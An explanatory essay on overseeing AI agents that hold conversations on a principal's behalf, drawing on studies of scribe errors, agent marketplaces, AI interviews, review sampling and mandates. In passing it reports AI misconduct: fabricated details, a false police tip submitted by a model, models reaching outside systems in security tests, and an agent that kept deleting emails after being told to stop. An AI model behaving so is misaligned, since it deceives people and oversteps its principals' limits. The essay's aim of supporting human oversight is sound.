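A doctor who uses an AI scribe signs an account of a conversation they took part in. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at UC Davis Health in California, where 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The doctors examined 356 of the drafts and rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if left uncorrected.

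| Error | Share of drafts | Share of drafts where the doctor rated it 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The draft left something out | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| The draft made something up | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| The draft garbled something from the visit or gave it to the wrong person | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| The draft was biased against a group of patients | 1.1% | 0.6% |

About two-thirds of the drafts had no problems, and 5.3% had at least one error that posed a risk of serious harm. If a delegate's reports were equally reliable, an owner who sent it to 20 calls a month would receive about one report a month with an error that serious. Scribes have probably improved since 2024, but a negotiation may be harder to report than a consultation.

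Omissions were the most common error, though the doctors thought most of them mild. The exceptions included a draft that left out a CT scan the doctor had discussed. Another draft said the patient would take a medicine "for one month", though the doctor had made continuing it conditional. This is very close to reporting "30-day terms" without "if the owner confirms". The doctor rated the error 2, but had been in the conversation and could restore the condition.

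The scribe's vendor found that doctors signed 14.9% of 960 notes without editing them and changed 9% of the words in the typical note. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21.1% of 494 notes at a medical group in Hawaii needed no edits before they entered the patient's record.

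Whether a doctor edited a note doesn't prove how carefully they checked it. If two-thirds of drafts were fine, the doctors at UC Davis could have left many more alone than they did without being careless. A doctor who does edit a note can tidy up a clumsy sentence and still overlook a missing one. A company that counts edits to find out whether its staff are reading their reports would therefore learn something about their habits, but very little about whether they notice omissions.

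British family doctors gave a similar account in an August 2025 survey. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) report in *Ambient AI in primary care* that 141 of the 1,003 doctors used AI scribes. Of these users, 80% spent less time on paperwork and 55% thought the notes were better than standard ones. But 32% said they found errors often or always, and 14% described the errors they saw as significant to critical. Forty-one per cent corrected nearly all of their notes, and 16% corrected a tenth or fewer.

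These are the impressions of early adopters, who may be unusually fond of the technology, but the pattern of errors still shows where a reader should be suspicious. Doctors most often associated errors with consultations that had several patients or carers in the room (38%), followed by complex medical histories (35%) and patients whose first language isn't English (31%). The supply call resembles a consultation with several people in the room, because it has at least two people on the other side.

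One doctor commented that scribes "miss important bits". Another complained that the tool "makes every consult look the same", which made reviewing the notes less meaningful. After a difficult call, a human assistant might write a longer or more worried report than usual. If a delegate's reports all have the same polish and headings, the owner loses those hints about which ones to read more carefully.

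### Reading without a memory

Taylor and colleagues asked each doctor whether the draft left out anything the doctor would have included. Only someone who remembers the conversation can answer that well. Half of the reviews took place within four hours of the visit, but a quarter took place more than 21 hours after it. Memories are incomplete from the start and fade with time, so the doctors probably missed some omissions.

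The shop owner wasn't on the supply call, so they can't check the report against their own memory of it. They can check it against other things they know, but they will find only some errors that way.

| Line in the report | What would expose the error | Does the owner have it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The shop will pay its usual deposit." | Knowing that the shop has never paid one | Yes |
| "The price stays at last year's level, £12 a case." | Last year's invoice, which says £14 | Yes, after a search |
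| "Agreed: 30-day terms." | Remembering the words "if the owner confirms" | No |
| "Delivery in March." | Remembering that the colleague refused | No |

The first two lines contain false claims about the shop itself, so the owner can catch them without knowing anything about the call. The last two are wrong because of what they leave out, and they are consistent with everything the owner knows. An absent principal who doesn't check the record can therefore catch a fair number of inventions but hardly any omissions.

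Being present can make an omission harder to notice. A person who remembers the condition may mentally add it while reading "30-day terms" and not see that it is missing. The omission does no harm until someone else relies on the page. The patient's next doctor, who reads the note months later, is in the same position as the shop owner, and neither the UC Davis trial nor the British survey tested readers like that.

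People also learn how reliable their reports are by comparing them with what they remember. Suppose 18% of reports leave out something important. A reader who was present and notices half of these omissions will find a problem in 9 reports out of 100 and stay alert. An absent owner who notices a tenth of them will find a problem in about 2 out of 100 and may conclude that 98% of the reports are complete. The owner then becomes more confident because errors go unnoticed, and if Lee and colleagues are right about confidence, the owner will check even less.

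The owner can break this cycle at the start by listening in on a few calls and then reading the delegate's reports of them. This would take only a few hours, and the owner would learn how often the reports leave out something that mattered to them in particular.

### Project Deal

People can also fail to notice a loss even when no report has hidden it. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace in which AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each agent then had $100 to spend and traded with the others on Slack. The agents never checked back with their principals, even to get a deal approved.

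Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented instead by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. Participants didn't know about the difference. They exchanged real goods based on only one run, which used Opus throughout and produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

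The same people were selling the same things in every run, so Anthropic could measure how much a weaker agent cost them. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. After the trading, participants rated their results from all four runs, still without knowing which model had represented them in each.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | Statistically significant? |
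|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more | Yes |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Fairness of deals, where 4 is balanced | 4.05 against 4.06 | No |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | No |
| Preferred run, among 28 people who had each model once | 17 preferred Opus, 11 preferred Haiku | No |

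The price differences are considerable given that the median item cost $12. In the real run, each person sold and bought about 2.7 items on average. At that rate, using Haiku for both selling and buying would have cost a person about $14, not counting the deals it failed to make. But people rated Haiku's deals as equally fair.

Part of the explanation may be that fairness is hard to judge from one price. Someone who sees that a broken bike sold for $38 has no obvious reason to complain, and the buyer's delight doesn't show whether the price was fair. People could easily spot other kinds of mistakes, such as when one employee's agent bought him the exact snowboard he already owned.

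The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. If people chose at random, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 would happen about a third of the time. But with only 28 people, the result is also consistent with as many as three-quarters of people preferring the better agent's run. People may also have had good reasons to choose the Haiku run. They were ranking whole bundles of purchases and sales, and someone could reasonably prefer getting the book they wanted for $3 too much to getting a better price on something else.

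The experiment has other limits. The participants were volunteers who work for the company that makes Claude, they traded small things with colleagues, and only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. The completed deals weren't a random sample, so the estimated price differences may be too large if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities. AIs did all the bargaining, in writing. A supplier who bargains for a living might extract more from a weak agent than a friendly colleague's agent did. Anthropic adds that the lack of consultation doesn't reflect how it thinks people should use agents in the real world.

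Even so, the experiment identifies a loss that a better report couldn't reveal. Suppose the shop owner's delegate accepts £14 a case when a more skilful one would have got £13. The owner can't see the lost pound in a full transcript or a faithful, complete report, because the lower price never came up in the conversation. To detect the loss as the experiment did, the owner would need four parallel calls with the same supplier. An ordinary owner can get a quote from another supplier or check what they paid last year, and would learn more about the price from either than from rereading the transcript.

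Better instructions may not prevent such losses. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no significant effect on whether their items sold. It also had no significant effect on the prices they got or paid, once Anthropic controlled for their higher asking prices. The choice of model mattered much more, but principals may know little about the model a vendor has chosen, even though they can usually see their own instructions in full.

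Agents also said things about their principals that the principals hadn't told them. One agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, explained a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects Claude was playing the part of a person online. A principal who looked only at the list of deals would see the agreed outing but not the invented move.

### Job interviews with an AI

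Delegation worked well in a much larger experiment with real job applicants. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied a recruitment company that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the company randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The voice agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision.

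A recruiter then reviewed the audio, the transcript and the applicant's scores on a language and reasoning test, and decided whether to offer a job. When an AI had done the interview, the recruiter was in much the same position as the shop owner.

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Interviews that covered enough of the required topics | 39% | 42% |
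| Recruiters' average interview score, from 1 to 3 | 1.90 | 2.01 |

Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Among people who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to still be employed after a month. If recruiters had simply been more lenient with applicants they hadn't met, the extra hires should have done worse. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), a revision of the same paper, also reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Of the recruiters surveyed, 61% had expected the AI's interviews to be worse.

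When the AI held the interview, the recruiters sensibly relied less on the interview, which they hadn't heard, and slightly more on the language test, which didn't depend on it. An interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points when recruiters had held the interview themselves, and by about 7 when the AI had. The shop owner could likewise give more weight to a written quote than to a line in the report about what the supplier said.

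It probably helped that the AI only gathered information and couldn't commit the company to anything. A bad interview could lose the company a good applicant, but the AI couldn't hire a bad one. It probably also helped that the AI and the recruiter shared a guide of at most 14 topics the conversation should cover. This makes gaps much easier to see, so a recruiter who knows the guide can notice that nobody asked about working night shifts without having been there. An owner could give the delegate a similar list for the supply call, covering payment, delivery dates and volume prices, and check the report against it, which would catch a missing topic but not a missing objection.

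The company also had tens of thousands of interviews and could later check who started work and who stayed. A shop with one supply contract a year gets no such statistics. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI hiring systems, warns that results from one provider, one labour market and one kind of job may not carry over to others. According to Chicago Booth Review, Jabarian thinks today's voice AI best suits structured, high-volume roles. The experiment also measured hiring outcomes, not how much of each recording the recruiters listened to or what they missed.

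Some conversations failed outright. Five per cent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the system had technical trouble in 7% of cases. Recruiters could at least see these failures, because an interview that stops after two minutes leaves a short transcript.

Reviewing the interviews also took time. The AI contacted people hired through the remote process sooner, but their median wait from first contact to the offer decision rose from 2.58 days to 6.69. Recruiters who hadn't held an interview themselves had to fit the review into their queue before they knew how it went. On the supply call, the supplier wants an answer by Friday, so the owner could lose the deal by waiting that long.

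## The cost of reviewing conversations afterwards

A shop owner who sends a delegate to one contract call a year has time to play back the whole recording. Full review is impractical for a business whose delegate takes 20 half-hour calls a day, because listening to ten hours of audio would take as long as making the calls and cancel the time saved by delegating.

Reading a transcript is faster than listening to the call, but reading every transcript still takes too long. At 150 words a minute, a half-hour call comes to 4,500 words, which takes 18 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Twenty transcripts take six hours, while twenty 250-word reports take 20 minutes. Most principals will read the reports and check the record of a few calls. How they should choose those calls depends on whether they want to learn how the delegate behaves in general or check that a particular deal is sound.

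### What a sample can show

Suppose 2% of calls contain a serious problem, such as a commitment outside the mandate or a refusal that the report left out. A randomly chosen call has a 98% chance of being free of one, so the chance that *n* random calls include at least one problem is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. For this to reach 95%, 0.98ⁿ has to fall to 0.05:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

The owner therefore needs to review 149 calls, assuming the reviewer notices every problem. If the reviewer catches only half, the chance of finding a problem in any one call falls to 1%, so 0.99 replaces 0.98 and the number of calls rises to 299.

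| Calls with a serious problem | Reviews needed if the reviewer catches all | Reviews needed if the reviewer catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,197 |

The delegate for the business with 20 calls a day handles 299 calls in three weeks, and the reviewer needs about 150 hours to listen to them. If the reviewer finds no serious problems, the owner can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of calls have one, provided the reviewer catches half of the calls that do.

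That is useful for deciding whether to keep using the delegate, but it doesn't show whether any particular call outside the sample had a serious problem. At a 2% rate, 100 of a year's 5,000 calls would have one. A sample of 299 would include about six of them, and the reviewer would catch about three. The other 97, which could include the supply call, would go unnoticed.

The calculation also assumes that all calls are equally likely to go wrong. If contract calls go wrong 10% of the time and dinner reservations almost never do, the owner should sample only contract calls, where 59 reviews are enough. If the vendor replaces the delegate's model, the old sample no longer applies and the owner has to review a new one.

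### When one call is worth reviewing

For a single call, the owner can compare the expected benefit of a review with its cost. Let *p* be the chance that the call has a serious problem, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches it, *L* the loss that the owner could still avoid, and *c* the cost of the review. A review is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

If the owner values an hour at £40, listening to a half-hour call costs £20.

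| Call | *p* | *d* | *L* | Expected benefit | Cost | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary call, full review | 2% | 50% | £1,000 | £10 | £20 | No |
| Flagged call, full review | 10% | 50% | £1,000 | £50 | £20 | Yes |
| Flagged call, reviewed late | 10% | 50% | £300 | £15 | £20 | No |
| Ordinary call, five-minute check | 2% | 30% | £1,000 | £6 | £3.33 | Yes |

If a review costs £20 and catches half of problems, and £1,000 is at stake, it breaks even when the chance of a problem is 4%. An automatic omission flag can bring a call above that threshold. At the rates the list-and-check prompt achieved on medical notes, a flag would raise the chance from 2% to about 11%. Review can also become worthwhile with a less thorough check that costs much less, as the last row of the table shows.

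An owner can't know *p* or *d* in advance, but the rule needs only their product. The owner can estimate it from a random sample of calls, as the share in which the reviewer finds a problem. If the reviewer finds problems in three of 299 calls, the product is about 1%, and the owner doesn't need to know how common problems are or how many the reviewer misses.

The rule undervalues early reviews, since finding a problem in the first week also helps the owner write a better mandate for every later call. It can also undervalue reviews of calls whose losses are hard to estimate in money, such as a call that annoys a supplier of twenty years.

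### How delay shrinks the benefit

*L* covers only the loss that the owner can still avoid, so it falls while the recording waits for review. Suppose the owner could avoid all of a £1,000 loss on the day of the call and £100 less with each day that passes. The expected benefit of reviewing a flagged call then starts at £50 and falls by £5 a day. After six days it equals the £20 cost of the review, and any later review would cost more than its expected benefit.

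In practice, losses tend to increase suddenly at deadlines. On the supply call, one deadline is Friday, when the supplier expects an answer, and another is the last day a different supplier could still deliver the spring stock in time. Reviewing the call on Thursday might save the order, but by Saturday the principal might only learn what went wrong.

Random sampling is very slow by this standard. If the business reviews one random call a day, it has a 1% chance each day of catching a problem, so it takes 100 working days on average to catch the first one. By then the delegate has made 2,000 calls, of which about 40 had a serious problem.

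A false police tip in Philadelphia shows how long an agent's action can go unnoticed. Anthropic had assigned its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July 2026, the model filled in a form on a police site about unsolved murders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), it wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". Its instructions prohibited actions such as logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

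Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They hadn't known about the tip until Anthropic told them, although it was in their own records. It had gone to spam, for reasons they didn't explain, and never reached a detective.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The tip had little impact because the recipient's spam filter caught it, not because anyone reviewed it. If it had gone through, detectives might have spent the last week of July looking for a witness who didn't exist, and discovering the error in September could not have recovered that time. The tip was sent through a web form, but a mistake is more likely to take effect in a live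 conversation, where a supplier who hears "Agreed" may act on it.

Review can also come late because a search misses relevant transcripts. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had got into outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The AI agent that did the searching missed a set of transcripts that belonged in the scan. Staff noticed the missing transcripts in August, while preparing material for the evaluation organisation METR, and found a fourth incident from January.

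Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then read. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Random sampling would have been impractical here, because someone would have had to read more than half of the 481 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the four incidents. When serious problems are that rare, a reviewer needs to search for the traces they are likely to leave. A business could copy the two stages by first searching every transcript for money, dates, refusals and the word "if", and then having a second model read the calls that match. The owner would read only the calls that the second model flagged as troubling, plus a few random calls that didn't match the search, because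 those are the only way to learn what it misses.

### Links from the report to the record

Provenance links, which lead from a phrase in the report to its source in the record, help a reviewer find the relevant part of a call without going through all of it. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, tested them on medical notes that GPT-4 had summarised. Hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note.

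Twenty people completed the experiment, most of them members of a patient and family advisory council. They answered four questions about summaries that contained real GPT-4 hallucinations and four about summaries that doctors had verified, half of them with links. An answer counted as correct only if the reader ticked all the right options out of five.

| | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
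| Correct answers, summary with a hallucination | 70% | 12.5% |
| Correct answers, verified summary | 90% | 75% |
| Average time per question, summary with a hallucination | 1.8 minutes | 2.9 minutes |

The difference for verified summaries could be due to chance, but the difference for hallucinations is far too large for that. Even so, readers with links weren't significantly more confident in their answers than readers without them, who got seven out of eight hallucination questions wrong. The owner therefore shouldn't wait to feel doubt before clicking a link.

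If an owner's time is worth £40 an hour, a 1.8-minute check costs £1.20. With £1,000 at stake and checks that catch half of all problems, checking is worthwhile if the chance of a problem is above 0.24%. An owner with working links could therefore reasonably check every commitment in every report.

As in the tests of meeting recaps, the questions told people which points to examine, which makes the links look more useful than they would otherwise. The notes were also short, typically 300 words, while the transcript of the supply call has more than 20 times as many. Links might save even more time in a longer record, which is harder to search without them, but they might also be less accurate.

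Once GPT-4 had written the summary, the system used further prompts to split it into claims and match each one to a passage. It didn't record which passages GPT-4 had used while writing. Medical experts checked 159 of the links and found 129 completely correct, 18 with slight differences in meaning and 12 wrong. A wrong link can mislead readers, who may assume that any highlighted passage supports the claim.

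Correcting the links takes experts a long time. Kambhamettu and colleagues found that it typically took 10 to 25 minutes to validate one summary of about 150 words against its 300-word source, which takes two minutes to say aloud. An owner with 20 calls a day wouldn't have time for that and would have to rely on unchecked links.

Links can also start only from something the report mentions. On the supply call, a link from "30-day terms" leads to the delegate's own sentence, which includes the condition "if the owner confirms". A link from "delivery in March" leads to the supplier's offer, and the owner will find the colleague's refusal by reading the next turn. But the report doesn't mention better prices for larger orders, so it has no link to that part of the call.

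The same interface partly remedied this by letting readers hold down a key to highlight every passage of the source that the summary covered. Two participants noticed passages that the summary hadn't covered but that they wanted to understand, and three wanted to select such passages and get a summary of them on demand. In the transcript of a 45-minute call, most of the unhighlighted text would be greetings and talk about the old invoice, but an owner scrolling through it could spot the word "prices".

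People who have links don't necessarily act on what they find. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that breaks a language model's answers about research papers into claims and shows each one beside the evidence. Twenty-six researchers trusted the model's text significantly less with this tool than with ordinary citations, yet they edited the text about as much either way. The paper attributes this to time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface. Readers in the 2024 experiment used the links because they had to answer a question. An owner with 20 reports and no questions to answer is more like the researchers than those readers.

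The amount of text a link brings up also matters. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) had eight people check a language model's answers about documents using passages from a system called BLIP, ordinary search results, and no evidence. One complained that the evidence from search looked "more like a search result than provenance", because it didn't explain the answer. Long evidence was hard to interpret even when all of it was necessary. When participants had no evidence or too little, they often went back to searching for keywords, which won't help an owner find a remark they don't know about.

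### Highlights, chapters and questions

The format of the report also affects how much a principal can learn in a few minutes. *Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items* (Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues, 2023) compared two formats at Microsoft. The highlights format listed key points and tasks in a sentence or two each, and clicking one showed the surrounding transcript, up to three sentences on either side. The chapter format divided the meeting by topic and gave each chapter a heading and a one-line summary. Readers could open a chapter to see short notes, and open a note to see the transcript.

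Seven employees tried both on their own meetings from the previous week or two. Highlights were quicker for finding tasks, but six people found some irrelevant, and the reasoning behind decisions tended to be missing. One participant's group had argued about what to do before settling on a smaller dataset, but the recap had "no notes about any of that discussion", and the six surrounding sentences weren't enough to explain the decision.

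With chapters, participants looked over the headings, opened the ones they cared about and read the transcript when they needed to. Six of the seven found the overview useful. One thought a colleague who had missed the meeting could understand it in five minutes, though nobody tested this. The participant closest to being absent, who had joined while driving and paid only partial attention, preferred the chapters despite their errors because they were understandable.

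The models behind both formats are long out of date, and seven people is a very small sample. But the chapter format has an advantage for an absent principal that doesn't depend on the model. The system wrote one note for every eight sentences, whatever they contained. At eight words a sentence, the supply call would produce about 105 notes. A remark about prices for larger orders would share a note with only seven other sentences, whereas in a 250-word report it would share the space with the rest of the call.

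| Format | What the owner reads about the supply call | Time | What the owner may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 250 words of decisions and tasks | 1 minute | Objections and passing offers |
| Chapters | 105 notes of 15 words | 6 minutes | A remark that its note leaves out |
| Full transcript | 6,750 words | 27 minutes | Whatever they skim past |
| Recording | Everything audible | 45 minutes | Whatever they don't attend to |

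More detail doesn't always improve understanding. Asthana and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred scanning transcripts to playing audio or video, but then missed the overall picture and were overconfident about what they remembered. Replaying a meeting from the stand-in's position, as viewers did in the virtual-reality study, takes as long as the meeting itself.

The Microsoft participants could also add notes that the AI had missed. Four did, but three of them had to check the raw transcript to think of anything to add, even though they had attended the meeting.

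*MeetMap* (Chen, Yap and colleagues, 2025) turns an online meeting into a map of linked boxes for questions, ideas, pros and cons, with a colour for each speaker. Ten pairs of people held 30-minute discussions with it. In one version the AI drew the map, and in the other it wrote the boxes and the participants arranged them. Participants understood the conversation better when they arranged the boxes themselves, but valued the AI's map for reviewing the meeting later.

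Someone who wasn't there can get only the second benefit. Still, a map suits the supply call because it has a place for objections. The question "Can you deliver in March?" would lead to the supplier's offer, and a "con" box in the colleague's colour, attached to that offer, would mention the missing drivers.

The owner can also ask questions about the record, which takes seconds, but the answers depend on what the system searches. *AutoMeet* (2025) describes a trial in automotive engineering in which GPT-4o summarised meetings and a chatbot answered questions by looking up the stored summaries. Users complained about the quality of the summaries, and GPT-4o was instructed to leave out names. A chatbot like that couldn't tell the owner who objected to March, because the summary would omit the name, so the owner needs a tool that searches the transcript.

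The owner can write a few general questions once and have the system answer them for every call. "What did anyone refuse?" and "What conditions did anyone attach?" would reveal both problems in the supply call's report. "What did the other side offer that we didn't take up?" might reveal the volume prices. Each answer should quote the transcript, though an answer of "nothing" has no passage to quote.

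### Reviewers who rarely find anything

All these calculations use a fixed catch rate for the reviewer, but that rate may well fall when there are few problems to catch. If 2% of calls have problems and the reviewer catches half of them, there is about an even chance of finding nothing in the first 69 calls. After that, it would be natural to read the next one less closely. If the catch rate fell from 50% to 30%, the sample needed for 95% confidence would grow from 299 calls to 498, and the break-even point for a £20 review would rise from 4% to 6.7%. The owner wouldn't notice the change, because a run of clean reviews is also what they would expect from a reliable delegate.

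Filtering the calls first may help keep the reviewer attentive as well as reduce the cost. Among calls with a 10% chance of a problem, the same reviewer would find a problem in one of every 20 calls instead of one of every 100.

Leaving out what doesn't need human judgement also saves reviewers' attention. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), two staff members reviewed an AI agent's files on ten scholars. Their workbook showed each finding with its source and the agent's reasoning, and left out details that wouldn't help them judge it. They didn't check publications individually, because the agent had taken those directly from indexed databases. A business could similarly have software check booking times against the calendar, so that its reviewer only has to check what people said.

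The two reviewers in that study worked without seeing each other's ratings. If each reviewer catches half of the problems in calls, adding a second independent reviewer would raise the combined rate to 75%. On a call flagged as having a 10% chance of a problem, with £1,000 at stake, the second review adds £25 of expected benefit and costs another £20, so it is barely worth doing. It isn't worth doing if both reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of problem, such as a muttered doubt.

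A business can measure its reviewer's attention by planting errors. Airport security does this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. For calls, someone could take old reports, delete a condition or a refusal from each, and mix them into the reviewer's queue, making sure that nobody orders stock based on them. If the reviewer catches 12 of 20, the best estimate of the catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The test also covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, so a reviewer who has learned to look for missing conditions may still miss an offer of better prices.

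## Authority, consultation during the conversation and ratification

An owner who reviews the supply call afterwards can only find out what the delegate has already said. They have more control if they decide beforehand what the delegate may accept, or answer its questions while the supplier is still on the line. A delegate could consult the owner during a call, although the agents in Project Deal never checked back with anyone.

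### Writing the mandate

A mandate can settle some points, bar others and reserve the rest for the owner.

| Part of the mandate | Example for the supply call | What the supplier hears |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Any delivery day in the agreed week | "Tuesday is fine." |
| Limit | Spend no more than £10,000 on the spring order | "We can't go that high." |
| Barred topic | The shop's other suppliers | "I can't discuss that." |
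| Point needing approval | Payment terms, minimum orders | "I'd have to check with the owner." |

The supplier sees the effects of the mandate but never the mandate itself. Most of the burden falls on the owner, who has to write it, but a rigid limit can also force the delegate to turn down a good deal. If the owner caps the price at £14 a case and the supplier offers £14.20 with free delivery worth £1 a case, the delegate has to refuse, even though the offer is better than £14 without free delivery.

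People also discover some of their preferences only when an agent goes against them. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants often didn't tell an agent which brand of toothpaste to buy until they watched it choose. Similarly, the owner may not think about minimum orders until a supplier asks for one.

The natural solution is to mark every doubtful point "ask me". Yan (2026) tested how well this works in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where 113 people with no software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the person had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved every action, another decided only on actions that a model escalated, and a third wrote standing rules, choosing "allow",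 "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model screened first | Wrote standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Questions during the day | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules did worst because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered. Even so, the three groups felt about equally in control.

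Some of those approvals were probably sensible. Everyone in the rules group who had to decide let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would want. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, and nobody risked real money. But the result suggests that "ask me" postpones a decision until a moment when the owner may make it carelessly. An owner who knows their spending limit should write it down and save "ask me" for points that depend on the conversation.

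A written limit also works only if the delegate obeys it. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when told to. Separate software could enforce a limit by checking each sentence before the speech synthesiser reads it out, but this would lengthen the delay.

Such a check has to cover the whole call, because commitments add up. If the delegate accepts 300 cases at £14 and later another 500 at £13, the orders cost £4,200 and £6,500, each below the £10,000 limit, but they total £10,700. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call this a cumulative authorisation failure. They built a monitor that tracks how an agent's earlier steps lead to the next one, and it caught 89.2% of 120 violations. Blocking the actions it flagged reduced one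 agent's harmful actions from 43.3% of cases to 5%. The agents in that test handled files and emails, so a monitor for speech would also have to handle transcription errors.

### Pausing, agreeing provisionally and handing over

When the supplier raises a point that needs approval, the delegate has three ways to involve the owner.

| Method | What the supplier hears | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
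| Pause to ask | "Give me a minute to check with the owner." | Everyone waits, and the owner has to be reachable |
| Provisional agreement | "Yes, if the owner confirms in writing by Friday." | Neither side has a firm deal yet |
| Handover | The owner's own voice | The owner has to join, with little preparation |

A pause gives the owner a real veto, but it also shows the supplier where the delegate's authority ends. That isn't always bad, since human negotiators often try to gain time or avoid a concession by saying they need to check with someone. But if the delegate pauses four times, the supplier may reasonably ask to speak to the owner instead.

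A provisional agreement lets the call continue, but the supplier may keep its best price for a buyer who can commit, or sell the stock to someone else before Friday. The two sides should also settle what happens if the owner doesn't reply. A report that omits "if the owner confirms" can commit the owner to a deal they never considered if silence counts as a yes, or lose the deal if silence counts as a no. The second rule is usually safer for the owner. The system should send the request for confirmation separately from the report, so that a summariser can't drop it.

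Handing a call over to the owner makes sense when it has gone beyond what the mandate covers, but the owner then needs a briefing within seconds. That briefing has to be very short and, like any report, may omit something important. It should quote the supplier's last question and list the commitments made so far, so that the owner doesn't contradict something the delegate has just promised.

From 1 January 2027, a California law, AB 1609, will require companies with revenue above $500 million to put a customer through to a human or schedule a return call within 15 minutes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Each breach can cost a company up to $5,000. The shop is far too small for the law to apply, but the limit indicates how long legislators think a customer can wait. A supplier with other buyers may not wait that long.

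### When to interrupt

Asking is worthwhile when the loss it could prevent, weighted by its probability, is greater than the expected cost of the pause. Let *p* be the chance that the owner would refuse, *L* the loss if the delegate accepts anyway, *q* the chance that the pause loses the deal, and *V* the value of the deal. The delegate should ask when

*p* × *L* > *q* × *V*

On the supply call, the supplier wants a minimum order of 600 cases. The owner has a 5% chance of refusing, and accepting against their wishes would leave the shop with £2,000 of unsold stock, so asking avoids an expected loss of £100. Pausing to ask has a 2% chance of losing a deal worth £3,000, an expected loss of £60, so the delegate should ask. If the other figures stay the same, it should accept without asking when the chance of a refusal is below 3%.

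A provisional agreement may be better still. If it has only a 1% chance of losing the deal, its expected cost is £30, compared with £60 for the pause. The pause gains £40, so the provisional agreement is better if the owner receives the question intact more than 70% of the time (70% of £100, less £30, is £40). If reports often omit conditions, the pause is the better choice.

The delegate can also save up its questions and ask them together. Suppose that on each of three points there is a 2% chance that the principal would refuse, saving £2,000. Asking about one point is worth £40 on average, which doesn't justify a pause that costs £60, but asking about all three in a single pause is worth £120. This works only if nothing later in the call depends on the answers.

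In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied the timing of checks in long computer tasks. They extended Eric Horvitz's expected-utility rule for single decisions to tasks in which an early mistake spoils later steps. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred checks along the way to a single check at the end. Tasks with checks along the way took 13.54% less time because less work had to be redone. On a call, the owner can't redo anything, which makes early checks more valuable, but the supplier has to wait for each one, and their model doesn't include that wait.

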